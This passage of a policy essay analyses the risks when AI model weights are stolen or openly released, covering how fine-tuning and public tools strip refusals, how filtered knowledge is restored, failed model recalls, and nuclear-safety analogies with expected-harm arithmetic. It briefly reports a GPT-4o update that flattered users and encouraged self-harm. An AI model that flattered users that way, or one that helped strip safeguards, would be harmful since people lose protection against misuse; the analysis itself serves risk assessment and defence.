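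Ten thousand steps is a small amount of training. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips and used 300 million tokens, roughly 1/1,800 of the model's original training data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good data. The research dataset they used and its accompanying exams cost over $200,000 to make, and the dataset contains only fairly harmless stand-ins for real weapons knowledge.

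That bottleneck disappears where the missing data are public. Evo 2 is a DNA model whose training data excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Researchers have since trained it on those genomes and improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, so the filter may still have had some effect.

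Filtering whole documents also discards harmless text, since a report on farming may contain a single sentence about disease. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They couldn't train models large enough to be dangerous, so they tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents only reduced performance to that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. The token-filtered model did little better than guessing on two medical exams.

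An attacker needed 13 times as much text to restore the knowledge in that model as in one that had learned medicine and then gone through "unlearning", which is training meant to erase that knowledge. In the same experiments, as models got larger, an attacker needed a smaller share of the original training effort to undo either safeguard, though the share fell faster for unlearning. This matters because the models in these studies are tiny by current standards. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

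The one large test of filtering was disappointing. OpenAI cut several of the biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, but the model did as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained on the full amount. Presumably half of a large literature still contains most of the facts. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude from such mixed results that filtering can work for whole fields of science if developers do it thoroughly, but doesn't seem to work for general tendencies such as toxicity. They leave open whether it could work for hacking, where the dangerous knowledge is closely tied to the knowledge that defenders need. If a model's main danger is its skill at breaking into computers, there may be no way to filter out the danger without ruining the model's ability to program.

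A user can also give a filtered model the information it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well. A second defence, circuit breaking, which scrambles how a model processes harmful material, largely prevented this. But when attackers combined extra training with the supplied passages, all the defences failed, whether used alone or together.

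O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model. This is a fair answer for single facts, but it is less convincing for a strong model that can search the web by itself and turn a hundred papers into a plan, which a novice could not do with the same papers.

### Obstacles outside the weights

A model stripped of its safeguards still needs hardware to run on, which is an obstacle for the largest models. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes, or the memory of about ten Nvidia H200 chips. Few individuals own that much hardware, but a company or well-funded criminal group can rent it, and an intelligence agency could easily afford it. Hardware is hardly an obstacle for smaller models, which run on ordinary computers.

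Automatic tools have reduced the expertise needed to strip a model's safeguards, but not the expertise needed to carry out an attack. Small and medium-sized models are now easy to strip, while the largest are still awkward. Dombrowski and colleagues couldn't use their own toolkit to strip the 405-billion-parameter Llama on a server with eight high-end chips, and had to write separate code for a compressed version. Hadley reports that stripping a model of the very largest size often makes it perform worse, although researchers have managed targeted removal on a model with a trillion parameters. A person who wants to grow a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and laboratory practice, and these requirements stop many amateurs but few professionals.

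Many open-weight models come with licences that forbid harmful uses. A company with customers and a legal department has good reason to comply, but a terrorist doesn't, and the developer usually can't tell who downloaded the weights. A stolen model comes with no licence, so a company that knowingly used it would risk being sued. Weight theft is therefore less useful to a legitimate competitor than to a government or a criminal.

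Hosting platforms can deter casual users by halting downloads, but so far they have rarely done so. If code has educational value and a net benefit for security, GitHub, the code-sharing site that hosted the stripping tool in May, allows it even though people could misuse it. Stripped models circulate on the same public sites as the originals.

Criminal law still applies. Breaking into a hospital's network is a crime with or without AI, and stealing model weights is also a crime. The threat of prison deters people who have something to lose and expect to be caught. It is a weaker deterrent to a gang in a country that won't extradite its members, and it barely deters a foreign intelligence service. Losing the provider's logs also makes the law harder to enforce. Police can ask a company for the records of a hosted chatbot, but a model on the suspect's own machine may leave none.

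One skilled person can strip a model of its safeguards and pass it on, so each misuser doesn't have to overcome these obstacles alone. The creator of the tool from the *Financial Times* test says people have used it to make more than 3,500 modified models, which have been downloaded 13 million times. Most of those downloads were presumably for curiosity, fiction or research, but nobody needed to know how the removal works to download a model.

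The same holds for the more durable safeguards. Suppose that restoring filtered knowledge takes a dataset costing $200,000. Almost no individual would pay that, but if one group does and publishes the result, and 10,000 people use it, the cost comes to $20 each. A developer should therefore measure tamper resistance against the most capable person willing to share the result, since the average downloader's skill is a poor guide to how long a safeguard will last.

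Users of a stripped model may not need their own hardware either, because a company can host it for them. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. At the end of that month, a start-up in Palo Alto launched a version without many of the usual safeguards. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that the start-up advertises AI that "doesn't say no". A business like this brings back some control, because it can keep logs and close accounts, and it is subject to court orders. Hadley wants such hosts to check customers who run stripped models at scale. But the host decides how strict to be unless a government steps in, and a host in a permissive country might do nothing.

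### Losses in a theft and in an open release

Once a copy of the weights gets out, it loses all provider-side safeguards. Which other safeguards remain depends on whether the copy was stolen or openly released.

| Protection | After a theft | After an open release |
|---|---|---|
| Filters, monitoring and account checks | None on the stolen copy, but they still work for the developer's own customers | None that a downloader can't switch off, and misusers can avoid the hosted version |
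| Refusals | Removable, or absent from the start if the thief took an internal version | Removable, often within hours or days |
| Gaps in knowledge | Only those the developer had already created, which the thief may be able to fill | Those the developer chose to create, until someone fills them and shares the result |
| Cost of computing and expertise | Little obstacle to a state or a large criminal group | An obstacle for individuals, unless someone else runs the model for them |
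| Licence | None, so legitimate companies have reason to stay away | Binds companies and others who obey the law |

Before an open release, a developer can filter the training data and remove the safeguards from a test copy of the model, as OpenAI did. Filtering is the developer's most durable safeguard, but it has to happen before pretraining, so it is too late if the developer decides on an open release after the model is finished.

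Developers of hosted models have less reason to filter hazardous material out of their training data, because their own servers can block dangerous requests and the knowledge is valuable to vetted customers, such as the cyberdefenders who use Anthropic's Mythos models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a model without this material and keep it in a separate database, which the model could consult only when working for trusted users. Someone who stole only the weights would then lack part of what made the model dangerous.

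Even a finished model may exist in a version without refusals. For the gpt-oss comparison, Wallace and colleagues used a "helpful-only" version of o3, which complies where the public version would refuse. They also produced the worst-case version of gpt-oss, and OpenAI did not release that version's weights. Such versions are useful for safety testing, but a thief who copied one would have no refusals to remove. An estimate of theft risk that assumes a thief needs time to strip refusals from the public model could therefore be too low. A developer should guard its test versions at least as closely as the model it sells.

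## In what sense the loss is irreversible

Hardware costs and gaps in a model's knowledge can slow down whoever holds a copy of the weights, but they don't restore the developer's control. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write that open-weight models come with "no undo button".

A change is irreversible if developers and governments have no acceptable way to undo it. People who call the loss of weights irreversible may mean that nobody can recall the copies, that the developer can't regain control over the model's use, or that nobody can repair the harm. They often treat these as one claim, though each can be true without the other two.

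### Copies, control and harm

A developer could in principle release copies of a model and still control their use. Casper and colleagues describe a scheme in which the developer publishes an encrypted model that can process only requests the developer has encrypted. Millions of people could then hold copies that nobody can recall, but none of them could use the model without the developer. So far the technique works only on models with tens of millions of parameters, far too few for a modern chatbot.

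Control can also stay lost after the copies are gone. Suppose the police seize a thief's only copy and erase it, but the thief has already trained a second model on the first one's answers. The developer still has no control over the second model. Even brief access to the weights may teach a thief something that remains useful after the copy is erased. Bengio and colleagues warn that misusers can study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

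A model can cause permanent harm even if its weights are never stolen or released. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. If a user had acted on the encouragement before then, restoring the old version would not have undone the injury.

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss is nearly the opposite case. Casper and colleagues report that the larger version is downloaded over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face alone, and OpenAI can't control or recall those copies. But OpenAI's worst-case test found only limited danger in the model, so there may be little harm to repair. Some serious harm can also be repaired. A company locked out of its files by ransomware can restore them from offline backups, but deaths in an epidemic are permanent.

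After an open release, the developer can almost never recall or control the model, but whether the harm is permanent depends on what people do with it. A risk assessment that records only "irreversible" omits this use, which determines how severe the event is.

### Why nobody can close an open model

A developer that keeps a model closed can still release its weights later, but it can't undo a release, because everyone with a copy decides whether to keep using it. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update on its own, but withdrawing gpt-oss would take the cooperation of everyone who has downloaded it.

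The chance of getting every holder to delete the file falls quickly to almost nothing as the number of holders grows. Suppose each holder would delete it on request with 99% probability, independently of the others. With *n* holders, the chance that every copy disappears is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% for 10 holders, 37% for 100 and 1 in 23,000 for 1,000. Real holders are much less likely to comply, and a single surviving copy is enough for someone to upload the file again.

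The asymmetry between releasing a model and keeping it closed is imperfect, because keeping it closed also causes permanent losses. A researcher who needs the weights this month and can't get them never recovers that time. The developer can prevent further losses of this kind whenever it likes by releasing the weights. But the option to release them later has value only while the model remains closed, and a theft can end that without warning.

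### A secret copy, a traded copy and a public one

How much anyone can do after a loss depends mostly on who has the file.

| Who holds the weights | Seizure | Negotiation | Takedown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, in secret | Only by sabotage or an attack on its data centres | Possible, since the state also wants to keep the model from terrorists | Nothing public to take down |
| Criminals who trade it | Possible if police reach every buyer early | Unreliable, since nobody can check that a thief has deleted the file | Removes advertisements and services that run the model |
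| Anyone, from mirrors around the world | Hopeless | Nobody to negotiate with | Deters casual users |

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider theft of a model by a rival superpower concerning, but think that publishing a model able to help with weapons of mass destruction may be far worse, because terrorists are much more likely than states to build bioweapons. They call only the published model "irreversibly proliferated".

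Two governments might agree to keep a stolen model from spreading further, much as the United States helped Russia secure its enriched uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed. Neither country stood to gain if terrorists got them.

The comparison works less well for recall. Inspectors can weigh uranium and ship it away, but a government that promises to delete a file can secretly keep another copy. An agreement would therefore have to restrict sharing the weights or running them. Chips are easier to count than files, and Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track AI chips and require firmware that switches a chip off if it turns up in the wrong country. This could limit what a smuggler or a small hostile state does with a copy that nobody can find. It would do little to limit a state that already owns plenty of chips, or anyone whose model runs on an ordinary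 computer.

Governments could also attack the sites where stolen weights are stored. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how sabotage of a rival's AI projects could escalate from covert interference to strikes on data centres. Even a successful strike might miss a backup of the weights, and it would do far too much harm to be an acceptable way to destroy one file.

If the state keeps its copy secret, that limits the damage. But the developer then depends on the thief's security, and nobody outside the state will know how good it is.

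Criminal trade in the weights is harder to contain, though perhaps not at first. A seller has a reason to keep copies scarce, because nobody will pay for a file that everyone already has. The police may therefore have a short period in which they could recover every copy by arresting a few people and seizing their machines. Once several buyers have resold the weights, this is no longer realistic. Paying the thief to delete the weights would be risky, since the thief could take the money and still sell them.

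Stolen weights that start out secret can later be traded and then published, but nobody can make them secret again once they are public. Detecting a theft on the first day is therefore more useful than almost anything the developer can do a month later.

### Attempts at recall

The best-documented attempt to withdraw a published model concerns Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from the New York company Runway. The first of two attempts came soon after Runway put the weights on Hugging Face in 2022. Stability AI, which had paid for the computing power, asked the platform to take them down as a leak of its intellectual property. A Hugging Face staff member, julien-c, announced the request in a public thread, *Legal issue(s)*. Runway's chief executive replied there that nobody had breached any rights, and Stability soon withdrew the request. One commenter quoted the model's licence, which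 gives everybody an "irrevocable" right to copy and distribute the model.

The second attempt had a much more serious cause. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that he had found hundreds of images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a huge index of online images. Developers had used parts of the index to train Stable Diffusion. In PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos*, Thiel asked legitimate platforms to stop offering the older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion, so that it would disappear from "all but the darkest corners of the internet."

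Runway removed the model from Hugging Face on Thursday 29 August 2024. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes the company as calling this a "planned deprecation" of research models that it no longer maintained. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), written by safety experts who had been asking Runway and Hugging Face why the model was still up, says the removal was seemingly a response to their questions. Hugging Face told them that it had not removed the model. In the month before the removal, people and automated systems had downloaded the model more than 6 million times, making it the most popular image generator on the site.

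Civitai, another hosting site, still offered the model and hundreds of versions derived from it when Runway's page disappeared. A Civitai spokesperson said the site would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

Copies of the model were also available on Hugging Face after Runway removed its own. *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes itself as a mirror of Runway's abandoned page and gives instructions for downloading the weights. *Stable Diffusion v1.5* offers an archival copy. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* is a third user's conversion of a community copy for a different software library, and its file of about 3.6 gigabytes would fit on a cheap memory stick. The removal broke software that fetched the model from Runway's address, but muhammad-mujtaba-ai, in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down*, advised anyone affected to use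 another copy.

Microsoft has twice tried to withdraw a model it had released. In one case, in April 2024, its researchers released a language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded it. Someone later put the files of a smaller version back on Hugging Face, with a note that Microsoft had taken them down.

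The other case is VibeVoice, a model that turns text into up to 90 minutes of realistic speech. Microsoft published it on 25 August 2025. Eleven days later it removed the code because, according to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), people were using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a mirror of the model, reports that Microsoft took down the larger version's weights the same day, but that a user had uploaded a copy the day before. Volunteers restored the missing code, and another user on Hugging Face duplicated the rescued copy. The withdrawal was only partial, since Microsoft's own page still links to the smaller version's weights.

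None of these companies got its model back, but none tried very hard. They deleted their own pages, but the licences of Stable Diffusion and VibeVoice allowed everyone else to keep sharing the models, and the biggest hosting site continued to carry copies. A site that wanted to enforce a ban could automatically block files identical to the original. The owner of a stolen model could also demand its removal from law-abiding sites, since it would have granted no licence. These measures would probably remove the copies on Hugging Face, but not those on private drives or on sites that ignore such demands.

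These cases also reflect a selection effect, since nobody writes about it when a company deletes a model that was never copied. They show what happens to models that people want, which are presumably also the ones that matter for safety.

### Limiting harm without regaining control

Hosting platforms can remove harmful derivatives as well as the original, but the derivatives are difficult to find because there are so many models. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that journalists sent Hugging Face the addresses of models for making sexual deepfakes. Hugging Face removed some of them and left others up, so finding the models was not the only obstacle to removing them.

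Casper and colleagues survey methods that could help with the search. Researchers have reconstructed family trees of models from the weights alone, and statistical tests can show whether two models were trained independently. With such a test, a platform could recognise a renamed descendant of a withdrawn model even if the uploader hid its origin.

To trace a leak, a developer has to mark the weights beforehand. It can spread a faint pattern of noise across the numbers, or train the model to respond to a particular input in an unusual way. If every research partner receives a copy with its own mark, the developer can identify whose copy leaked. Meta might have learned this way who passed on LLaMA, and partners could be more careful if they knew they might be identified, but marking doesn't retrieve the file. Some marks depend on the software that turns the model's calculations into text,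 which a user can replace. Others can be hard to make both durable and inconspicuous. The developer also can't check for marks in a copy that a state keeps secret.

Marks in a model's output have similar limits. AEmotion Studio claims that Microsoft's precautions for VibeVoice (a spoken disclaimer, an inaudible audio watermark and a log of requests) are all part of the weights. The log can't be, because keeping one requires a server.

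Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that developers could claim to have hidden backdoors in their weights, whether or not they have, so that a thief would be afraid to rely on the model. A careful agency might then keep the stolen model away from its most sensitive work, but it would be unlikely to discard it.

After a theft the developer still has its own copy of the model. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can run it on widely used programs and report the flaws to their makers, ideally before the thief finds them. It can also warn likely victims, such as hospitals or electricity companies. Both steps require the developer to notice the theft and admit it.

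Other defences work no matter which model an attacker uses. DNA suppliers that screen orders can also check who is buying. Companies can install software patches, keep backups offline and divide their networks so that an intruder can't reach everything at once. AI can also help defenders. According to Bengio and colleagues, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown software flaws, reportedly stopped an attempt to exploit one in 2025.

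Such measures can lower *r*, the monthly harm in the earlier comparison of a theft with a jailbreak, and shorten *L*, the time for which the stolen weights stay useful, without removing any copies. How much they help is mostly guesswork, because Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well they work against AI-assisted attacks. Funding is also modest. The UK AI Security Institute's grants for protecting society against AI risks totalled up to £4 million, while private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024.

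### Whether the loss fades as models improve

Better models overtake a leading model within months, and open-weight models soon catch up with it, so a stolen copy may quickly come to offer nothing special. On this view, *L* is short even though the copies last forever, and calling the loss irreversible is an exaggeration.

The objection that a stolen model matters less once better ones exist is largely right for competition between states. An intelligence agency that steals a model to get ahead of its rivals loses the advantage when its rivals have a better one. But many other harms don't require an advantage over anyone. A person who wants to make a known pathogen needs a model that is good enough for the job, even if better models exist.

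A stolen model can enable a particular harm for as long as it is at least as capable as that harm requires. Releasing a better model changes neither the stolen model's capability nor the capability required. The requirement rises only when somebody improves the defences, which the better model can help with if the defenders have it and use it. The harm may therefore remain possible for years after the stolen model has dropped out of every ranking.

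*C* can also increase after the theft. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, such as further refinement or using more computing power to work through each answer. Someone with old weights can apply many of these techniques to them. Cheaper chips would also let more people run the model.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an old model that stayed useful to misusers. When Runway removed it, it was nearly two years old and Stability had already released later versions, yet it was still the most popular image generator on Hugging Face. Thiel's study had also identified it as the most popular one for explicit images. Its age was probably part of the attraction. Stability says that it trained the later models on filtered data and gave them robust safeguards against abuse images, so they were worse for making such images.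 Most of the old model's 6 million monthly downloads presumably had nothing to do with abuse, but they show that people keep using an outdated model when it suits them.

A newer model replaces the stolen one for a misuser only if it is as capable and has as few safeguards. If such a model is freely available, the stolen copy no longer adds much harm, although the harm continues.

How quickly defences catch up with a stolen model depends heavily on the danger. In cybersecurity they may do so within months, if companies use better models to find and patch every flaw the stolen one could exploit, though old equipment that nobody updates stays vulnerable for longer. Biology is slower because vaccines take time to develop, and each protects against only some pathogens. Defences can do almost nothing about abuse images, since no equivalent of a patch or vaccine makes them harder to produce with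 a model someone already has.

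## Sudden total loss compared with gradual failure

When a model's weights are stolen or openly released, all of the provider's safeguards stop working on the copy at once, even if defences eventually catch up with the model. Most other failures of an AI model spread more slowly or affect fewer safeguards. Nuclear engineers have long studied accidents that are both sudden and total, and some of their ideas also apply to model weights. But according to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), AI developers had applied few of the principles that other dangerous industries have refined over decades.

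### Cliff edges, common causes and bypasses

The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines a cliff-edge effect as an abrupt change to severely abnormal conditions after a small change in an input. For example, a plant behind a sea wall stays dry while the water is just below the top of the wall, but a slightly higher wave can flood the whole site.

A common-cause failure occurs when a single cause, such as a design flaw, a maintenance mistake or a natural disaster, makes two or more parts of a plant fail. Such failures defeat the purpose of having backups. Suppose a plant has two emergency generators, each with a 1% chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. If there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance that a flood disables both, the chance of having no generator rises to about 11 in 10,000. The University of Idaho's *Common cause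 failures* gives such failures as one reason why traditional reliability models can seriously underestimate risk.

Both effects contributed to the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011. An earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the emergency diesel generators started as designed. About an hour later, a roughly 14-metre tsunami knocked out generators and seawater pumps (Takada, Itoi and colleagues, 2019, *Development of Seismic Countermeasures Against Cliff Edges*). The operators could no longer cool the fuel, hydrogen explosions followed, and radioactive material spread beyond the site. One generator kept working and supplied reactors 5 and 6.

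The loss of model weights is a clear common-cause failure. One successful theft defeats a provider's filters, monitoring, rate limits and account checks on the stolen copy, even if these safeguards look independent because they are separate programs run by separate teams.

The IAEA's term "bypass" fits even better. It means a route by which radioactive material from the reactor core reaches the environment without passing through the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. At Fukushima the water disabled the generators, whereas after a theft the provider's filters still work on customers' requests, but the thief's requests don't go through them. The provider may therefore see nothing unusual. The IAEA adds that an operator may create such a route intentionally, so the comparison also covers open release.

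The cliff-edge effect is a looser fit. A theft does resemble one, since a weight file is of little use until a thief has nearly all of it. With only half the file, the thief probably can't run the model. A reused password or an unpatched server may determine whether the thief gets the rest. A draft of the IAEA's *External Events Excluding Earthquakes in the Design of Nuclear Installations* interprets "input" broadly enough to include the condition of equipment and the size of a hazard, so nuclear engineers would count these weaknesses as inputs. But a theft can also follow a large change, such as a government making the model a top priority for its spies.

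An open release can happen without any smaller change coming first. The developer plans it and can call it off at any time before publication. Reactor operators also sometimes release gas on purpose, to relieve pressure in the containment during an accident, but the IAEA wants them to do so only as a last resort. They vent gas only to prevent something worse, whereas people want open models for their own sake.

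Takada and colleagues define a cliff edge in another way, which suits theft better. When engineers plot a plant's possible accidents by probability and consequence, a cliff edge is a point where a slightly less likely accident is much worse. On a similar plot for an AI model, theft of the weights might be nearly as likely as a very bad jailbreak but have much worse consequences. An open release doesn't belong on the plot because the developer decides whether it happens.

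They also propose "knowledge-oriented" cliff edges, where people go beyond what their data and theories cover. Seismologists had believed, from 300 years of data, that no earthquake much above magnitude 8.5 would strike that part of Japan, but the one in 2011 had a magnitude of about 9. A developer that loses its weights is in a similar position, because it has mostly tested the model with its refusals in place and on its own servers. Someone with the weights can retrain the model and connect it to tools that no tester tried. The loss therefore makes the harm harder to predict as well as larger.

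### Three safeguards and one theft

A simple calculation shows how a rare total failure can outweigh frequent small ones. Suppose a hosted model has three safeguards, and each lets through 10% of misuse attempts, independently of the others. An attempt succeeds only if it gets past all three, so 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attempts succeed. (Success here means that the model helps. The misuser may still fail to do any damage.)

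Now add a 2% chance that the developer loses the weights at the start of the year. Suppose that everyone who wants to misuse the model then gets a copy, and that every attempt succeeds. The expected share of successful attempts over the year is

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 2.1%

About 95% of this total comes from the loss of the weights. Improving the safeguards so that together they let through a tenth as much would reduce the total by only about 4%, and even perfect safeguards would reduce it by less than 5%. Halving the chance of losing the weights would reduce it by about 48%.

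The safeguards are still very valuable, because without them every attempt on the hosted model would succeed and the total would be 100%. Improving them further achieves so little because they already prevent nearly all the misuse they can.

British nuclear inspectors have noticed the same pattern in natural hazards. UK plants are designed to withstand earthquakes and floods with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000. In *Recent Changes to ONR's Safety Assessment Principles*, Thompson, Allmark and colleagues (2015) expect most of the remaining risk to come from more severe events. They therefore want operators to find out how severe an event would have to be before the plant loses its safety functions. They also want operators to check for a "cliff edge", meaning that an event slightly beyond the design level would do far more harm.

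### When only some attackers have the weights

The assumption that every misuser gets the weights is roughly right after an open release or a leak to a public site, but wrong when a state steals the weights and keeps them secret. Suppose people with the weights make a fraction *a* of all misuse attempts after the loss, and everyone else still has to get past the three safeguards. The share of attempts that succeed in a year with a theft is then *a* + (1 − *a*) × 0.1%, instead of 100%.

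| Share of attempts made by people with the weights (*a*) | Expected share of attempts that succeed | Reduction if the safeguards let through a tenth as much | Reduction if the chance of loss halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.1% | 4% | 48% |
| 10% | 0.30% | 30% | 33% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 75% | 8% |

When *a* is 1%, the developer instead gains far more from better safeguards than from better security. The stolen copy accounts for half of the successful attempts when *a* is about 5%.

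However, these figures give equal weight to an intelligence agency's attack on a power grid and a teenager's attempt to write a virus. Suppose the holders of the weights make only 1% of attempts, but each success with the stolen copy does 100 times as much harm as any other success. The stolen copy then accounts for about 95% of the expected harm. A developer that worries mainly about states should therefore not be much reassured by the bottom row of the table.

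Two other assumptions make the original figure of 2.1% too high. The first is that the theft happens at the start of the year. It can happen in any month, so on average it leaves only half of the first year for misuse, which lowers the total to about 1.1%, although the copy can still be misused the following year. The second is that no safeguard survives, when one might. If everyone has the weights but nine out of ten attempts still fail because of gaps in the model's knowledge, the expected share is about 0.3%.

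### Counting the days

The total harm from a failure is the harm it does per day multiplied by the number of days it lasts. Suppose a jailbreak and a stolen copy of a model do equal harm per day. If the provider finds and fixes the jailbreak in 14 days and the copy stays useful for 300, the theft does about 21 times as much harm. If misusers can get an equivalent model elsewhere after 90 days, the theft adds harm only until then, and the ratio falls to about 6.

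However, a jailbreak may do more harm per day than a theft. A jailbreak of a popular hosted model can spread to thousands of people within hours, while a secret copy in a government data centre may have a few dozen users. To match the theft's total harm over 300 days, the jailbreak would have to do about 21 times as much harm per day, which is quite possible if the thief uses the model sparingly.

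Jailbreaks are also much more common than thefts. One 14-day jailbreak a year causes 14 days of harm, while a 2% yearly chance of losing the weights for 300 days causes an expected 6 days. If each day is equally harmful, the yearly chance of theft would have to be nearly 5% for theft to cause as much expected harm as one such jailbreak a year.

The earlier result that theft causes 95% of successful misuse assumed that the three safeguards fail independently, so a method that beats one doesn't help against the others. Like theft, a jailbreak that gets past all three is a common-cause failure, even though the provider still has the weights. If everyone can use such a jailbreak for 14 days each year, and everyone gets the weights after a theft, about 5.9% of attempts succeed, and the theft accounts for only about a third of those successes.

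Few jailbreaks are that complete. The one that led to the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June exposed a small part of the model's abilities. Still, a developer that multiplies its safeguards' failure rates together should first show that the safeguards fail independently. The IAEA expects this of nuclear plants. Designers must look for common causes that could disable several systems, and they may not justify weakening one layer by pointing to the others. An AI developer could do much the same by having testers attack all of its safeguards together, looking for one prompt that gets past them all.

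A theft is considerably worse than an equally likely jailbreak that does as much harm per day. But the total harm from a year's jailbreaks may still exceed the expected harm from theft, so a developer would be making a mistake if it spent its whole safety budget on guarding the weights.

### Failures that grow slowly

Some failures of hosted models cause almost no harm at first and then get worse. Misusers may gradually learn which phrasings a filter misses, or a monitoring team may fall further behind as the number of users grows. The provider has time to act on these failures, but only if somebody notices them.

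Suppose a fault does no harm at first, and its daily harm then rises each day by 1% of what a stolen copy does per day. After *t* days, its total harm equals 0.005 × *t*² days of the stolen copy's harm. If the provider repairs the fault after 60 days, the total is 18 days' worth, compared with 300 for the theft. If nobody repairs it, its total passes the theft's after about 245 days, when it is doing nearly two and a half times as much harm per day as the stolen copy. Because the total grows with the square of the time, finding and repairing the fault in half the time cuts the harm by three quarters.

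Slow failures are easy to miss because nothing dramatic happens on any particular day. The Discord group with access to Claude Mythos Preview kept using it at least until journalists found out. A leak to a public website is usually obvious within days. A secret theft removes the safeguards at once and also goes unnoticed.

People may also notice a failure and tolerate it. A stricter filter blocks more harmless requests, as Anthropic found when it repaired Fable 5, so a provider that fears losing customers may leave a known weakness unfixed. Withdrawing the model becomes harder as more people depend on it. A change counts as irreversible if nobody can undo it without unacceptable consequences. If hospitals rely on a faulty model and have no replacement, the consequences of switching it off may become unacceptable even though the developer still fully controls the weights.

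Sudden disasters often have causes that develop gradually. The IAEA calls an undetected deterioration in part of a safety layer a "latent weakness". At Fukushima, some of the weaknesses were known long before the tsunami. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), an American research institute, points out that European operators greatly improved their flood defences after the French plant at Blayais flooded in 1999, and Japanese operators knew about this. Fukushima's owner could have moved its emergency generators and batteries to higher ground or into watertight bunkers. It had also run simulations that the Japanese regulator failed to review.

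The theft of a model could have a similar history. Former employees' accounts might stay open, exceptions to the security rules might accumulate, and attackers might get better while the defences stay the same. When somebody eventually copied the weights, the developer would record a sudden failure, even though it would have had years to prevent it.

The risk from small increases in openness can add up. Suppose a developer gives the weights to 40 research partners, one at a time, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of leaking its copy. Once all 40 have copies, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%.

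A series of open releases can have a similar effect even if each one looks harmless. Suppose a developer publishes a new model only if it adds no more than 5% to the danger from the models already available. Fifteen releases that each add the full 5% would roughly double the danger (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.1). To prevent this, the developer would have to compare each model with a fixed starting point or limit the total increase across the series. The IAEA takes the second approach with nuclear plants. If a plant's designers set a target for the maximum frequency of large radioactive releases, the combined frequency from all possible accidents has to stay within it.

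### Practical elimination

Most of the reasoning so far has used expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. This approach compares expected loss with the cost of preventing the event or the benefits of allowing it. Practical elimination instead sets a fixed limit, requiring designers to make an outcome physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely.

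The IAEA reserves this rule for accidents that would have unacceptable consequences and that no reasonably practicable measure could mitigate. One example is a severe accident during maintenance, when the containment is open and the staff may be unable to close it in time. Preventing the accident is then the only protection. The developer of a dangerous model is in much the same position once the weights are out, because it can't contain them again.

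To show that they have practically eliminated such an accident, designers must first list every sequence of events that could lead to it, even those that seem unlikely, and then address each one separately. The IAEA prefers them to show that the laws of nature rule the sequence out. This demonstration can't depend on equipment switching on or staff acting correctly, so it is possible only in very specific cases.

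Otherwise the designers have to show with high confidence that the sequence is extremely unlikely. They need enough independent protections, with a margin for conditions worse than expected. Calculated probabilities can support the argument, but meeting a numerical target isn't enough by itself. The designers still have to consider any further reasonable ways to reduce the risk.

The demand for high confidence has a mathematical justification. Suppose an analyst calculates that the yearly chance of theft is 1 in 100,000, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is badly wrong and the true figure is 2%. The overall chance is then

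0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0002

That is about 1 in 4,800, roughly twenty times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake in the analysis. Further calculations with the same method would barely reduce it. An independent protection that still works if the analysis is wrong would reduce it much more.

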